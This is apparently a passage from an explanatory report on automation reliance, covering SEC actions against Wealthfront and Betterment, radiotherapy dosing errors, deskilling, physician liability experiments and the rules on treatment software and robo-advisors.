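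Wealthfront said it monitored all the accounts it managed for each client to avoid wash sales. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) establishes that it did not, and that wash sales could result from rebalancing or from the client's own trades. Wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. For a client with $10,000 of harvested losses, that would be $230, or $46 of tax at a 20% rate. This benefit was not always lost, since it could be postponed instead. The 2.3% figure includes seven months after Wealthfront stopped making the false claim, so the share may have been different while it was making the claim. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered undisclosed payments to bloggers and improper use of testimonials.

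Betterment's faults were more varied. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), the firm reduced its checks to every second trading day because of limits on trading volume, but kept telling clients that the service worked every day. Coding errors affected far fewer people, but dividing the losses by the number affected gives an average of about $1,570 per account, compared with $76 per client for the less frequent checks. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty into a fund for affected clients.

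### Why clients could not see the faults in their returns

A client who invested regularly and never overrode the software would have had no protection from any of these faults. The account balance would not have given them away either. Suppose 10% of a portfolio is in cash earning 1% while the rest earns an average of 6%. The cash costs the client 0.5 percentage points a year. If annual returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over n years has a standard error of 10/√n. For the missing half point to equal two standard errors, the client would need

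n = (2 × 10 / 0.5)² = 1,600 years

of returns. Clients could presumably see the cash itself on their statements, but they could not see Schwab's analysis of what it was likely to cost them.

Tax-loss harvesting is even harder to judge from returns, because the benefit appears on the client's tax bill. In the earlier example, the client holds a fund worth $9,000 whether or not the software harvests the loss. A missed harvest leaves no trade to examine, and a client would also expect to see no trades for months if prices had not fallen.

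Betterment's two coding errors were discovered after questions from a client in one case and an investment adviser in the other. The adviser used Betterment for several clients and asked about the level of tax-loss harvesting in their accounts. An adviser with many accounts can compare them and notice that some have unusually few harvests, which a client with only one account can't do.

Betterment's response also shows that an individual complaint can do little for other people. The company credited that adviser's clients about $9,000 for harvests missed because of the portfolio limits, but paid nothing to others with the same problem. When it emailed clients about one of the coding errors, it mentioned missed opportunities in 2018, although the error had lasted nearly three years.

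### How reliance leads to harm

Accepting wrong advice is the most obvious route to harm. There is no documented case of a cancer patient being harmed because a clinician followed a mistaken recommendation from treatment software. The closest evidence is from the dermatology experiment, in which physicians sometimes replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers. There is a real case among investors, in which Schwab's clients held the cash that its software allocated.

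Rejecting correct advice also costs investors money. The French savers who kept the final say over rebalancing lost about €4 a year this way on a €16,800 account, though someone who sells everything in a crash could lose much more. Nobody has shown that cancer patients did worse when clinicians overrode a sound recommendation, so the claim that this causes harm in oncology rests on argument.

Software can also repeat one error across many people. Betterment's clients are the clearest example among investors. In cancer care, the best-documented case involves an older kind of planning software and a human mistake. From 1982 to 1991, staff at a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent, England, corrected radiotherapy doses by hand for the patient's distance from the machine, although the planning computer had already done so. This left patients underdosed, and the hospital discovered the mistake only when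 it installed a new planning system. Ash and Bates (1994) investigated the clinical effects in *Report on the clinical effects of inadvertent radiation underdosage in 1045 patients*.

The computer in Stoke-on-Trent produced correct output, which staff made wrong by routinely adjusting it. A human check therefore does not always prevent repeated errors, since a department can teach the same unnecessary override to everyone who joins. For modern treatment recommenders, errors repeated on a large scale remain a plausible risk rather than a documented harm. If Watson had given the same bad advice at 230 hospitals, each might have seen too few similar patients to notice.

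The evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) cited in Osterman's slides *AI in Cancer Care* (March 2026). At four centres in Poland, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study compared two periods, changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen also differs from choosing chemotherapy, so the claim that oncologists or financial advisers lose skill by relying on recommendations still rests on analogy.

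### Who answers for a bad outcome

In the robo-advisor cases, the firm was responsible. US investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interest. The SEC needed to prove only negligence, not intent to deceive, under one of the main provisions it applied.

Firms can try to limit this responsibility by contract. In July 2018, a month after Betterment learned of the error affecting joint trust accounts, it added a clause saying it would not be liable for failing to harvest a particular loss at a particular time. It did not notify existing clients. The SEC treated the failure to notify them as a breach of duty but did not link the clause to the error. Investors who act on a general-purpose chatbot's advice may have no regulated adviser to hold responsible.

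A patient is likely to sue the clinician first, possibly along with the hospital. Memorial Sloan Kettering responded to the Watson reports by emphasising that treatment decisions require the physician's judgement. This is true of good practice, but it also lets a developer sell advice to hundreds of hospitals and leave each physician to answer for the errors they fail to catch. Most of the US oncologists surveyed by Hantel and colleagues thought developers should be responsible, but courts have decided few cases about this kind of software.

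A new EU Product Liability Directive will soon make claims against developers easier. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, so an injured patient could claim for a defect without proving negligence. It covers injury and property damage, but not a purely financial loss such as a missed tax saving.

### What mock jurors thought of physicians who rejected AI advice

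Physicians may decide whether to follow software partly by imagining how a jury would judge them. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argued that US negligence law encourages physicians to use AI mainly to confirm standard care. If a physician gives an unusual dose on the software's advice and the patient is harmed, the departure from standard care is easy to challenge in court.

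In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors judge physicians who accept or reject AI advice. Each of 2,000 US adults read one of four versions of a case in which an AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard drug dose, and the physician either accepted the advice or chose the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then judged whether the physician had acted reasonably.

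Physicians who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose were judged more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give a non-standard dose, and providing standard care instead, offered no similar protection.

This pattern may arise because jurors credit physicians both for providing standard care and for following the AI. If the AI recommends the standard dose, a physician who accepts it gets both kinds of credit, and one who rejects it gets neither. If the AI recommends a non-standard dose, the physician can get only one kind, and jurors seem to have given the two roughly equal weight.

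Fear of a jury like this one therefore pushes physicians towards standard care only when the AI also recommends it. When the AI recommends something else, that fear gives them little reason to prefer one dose over the other. This effect is less conservative than Price and colleagues predicted, and Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability may even encourage physicians to use AI.

Pressure to follow standard advice could harm unusual patients. Software might recommend the standard dose for a frail patient when the oncologist rightly thinks a lower one would be safer. If the oncologist lowers the dose and the patient does badly anyway, the oncologist has departed from both standard care and the AI's advice, the combination that jurors judged most harshly. An oncologist who expects this may accept a dose they would otherwise have reduced.

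The experiment had no version without AI, so it cannot show whether having the software raised or lowered the physician's overall risk. Participants also read a short description and decided alone, whereas jurors in a real trial would hear expert witnesses argue about what a competent physician should have done, then discuss the case together. A physician's behaviour also depends on what they believe jurors think, which may be quite different from what these participants thought.

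### Rules on treatment software in late 2026

A 2016 US law exempts some decision software from medical device regulation. The exemption can apply if the software supports health professionals, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A guideline-matching tool for oncologists may qualify, but a radiotherapy planner that works from scans does not. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

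Manufacturers of regulated devices must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. So if an oncologist rejects a dangerous recommendation before anyone is hurt, the hospital has no duty to report it, and the manufacturer may never find out. Manufacturers of exempt software have no device-reporting duty.

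No general federal rule requires a clinician to approve every AI recommendation, but professional standards and prescribing laws usually have that effect. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to review the records the AI creates and tell patients about its use.

One US rule came close to requiring override data. Standards adopted in 2024 required certified health-record software to let users give feedback on certain rule-based recommendations and export it with the action the user had taken. The standards did not apply this requirement to predictive AI or require hospitals to calculate an override rate. In December 2025, the health department proposed cutting back its certification requirements, including those for decision support.

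EU medical device law covers most software that informs treatment decisions. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, including those that might have led to death or serious harm, normally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. These duties, which do not yet apply, include keeping automatic logs and designing systems so that a person can understand, disregard or override the output. The Act mentions automation bias, but it doesn't explicitly require the logs to record whether a clinician accepted a treatment recommendation.

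Great Britain still bases its device rules on older EU law, under which much decision software counts as low-risk. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents, with deadlines similar to the EU's. Clinicians can report problems to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, but there is no general duty to record overrides.

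### Rules on automated investment advice

The EU, the UK and the US mostly apply the same duties to software as to human advisers, and none of them requires a person to approve every portfolio that a robo-advisor recommends. In the EU, a firm that uses an automated system remains fully responsible for checking that the advice suits the client, and the UK takes the same approach. In 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) withdrew a proposal that would have restricted how firms use predictive technology with investors.

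Data-protection law gives people in the EU and UK some right to human intervention when a decision made without meaningful human involvement significantly affects them. It is less clear whether this right covers an ordinary portfolio recommendation, particularly one the client is free to reject. The right is also of little use to people who don't know that anything has gone wrong.

| | Override rate must be recorded | Errors must be reported to a regulator |
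| --- | --- | --- |
| US treatment software | No | Serious harm and some malfunctions, if it is a regulated device |
| EU treatment software | No | Serious incidents, including some near misses |
| UK treatment software | No | Serious incidents |
| US robo-advisors | No | No general duty covering software errors |
| EU robo-advisors | No | Major technology incidents |
| UK robo-advisors | No | Problems that could cause serious harm to customers |

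Robo-advisors keep records that could be used to calculate part of an override rate. US advisers must retain client agreements and written communications about recommendations, and EU firms must document their suitability assessments. But the SEC found that Betterment could not produce accurate records of which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting between March 2016 and October 2017. Without those records, it is hard to tell whether the software wrongly ignored an account or its owner had never asked for the service.

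The reporting duties might not catch a similar error today. The EU's rules on technology incidents mainly target events such as outages and cyberattacks, and an unnoticed failure affecting 700 clients may not count as a major incident. The UK's Consumer Duty is broader because it requires firms to monitor how their customers fare and to remedy foreseeable harm they have caused. A UK firm that compensated only the clients who complained, as Betterment did, would have difficulty showing that it had met this duty.

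If hospitals had been required to log each rejected Watson recommendation and the reason, IBM and its customers could have seen which cancers caused the most trouble without relying on angry remarks to company executives. Such records would not have exposed Betterment's coding errors, because clients had nothing to reject. Finding those errors required a simpler check, comparing the list of clients who had switched the service on with the list of accounts the software was scanning.
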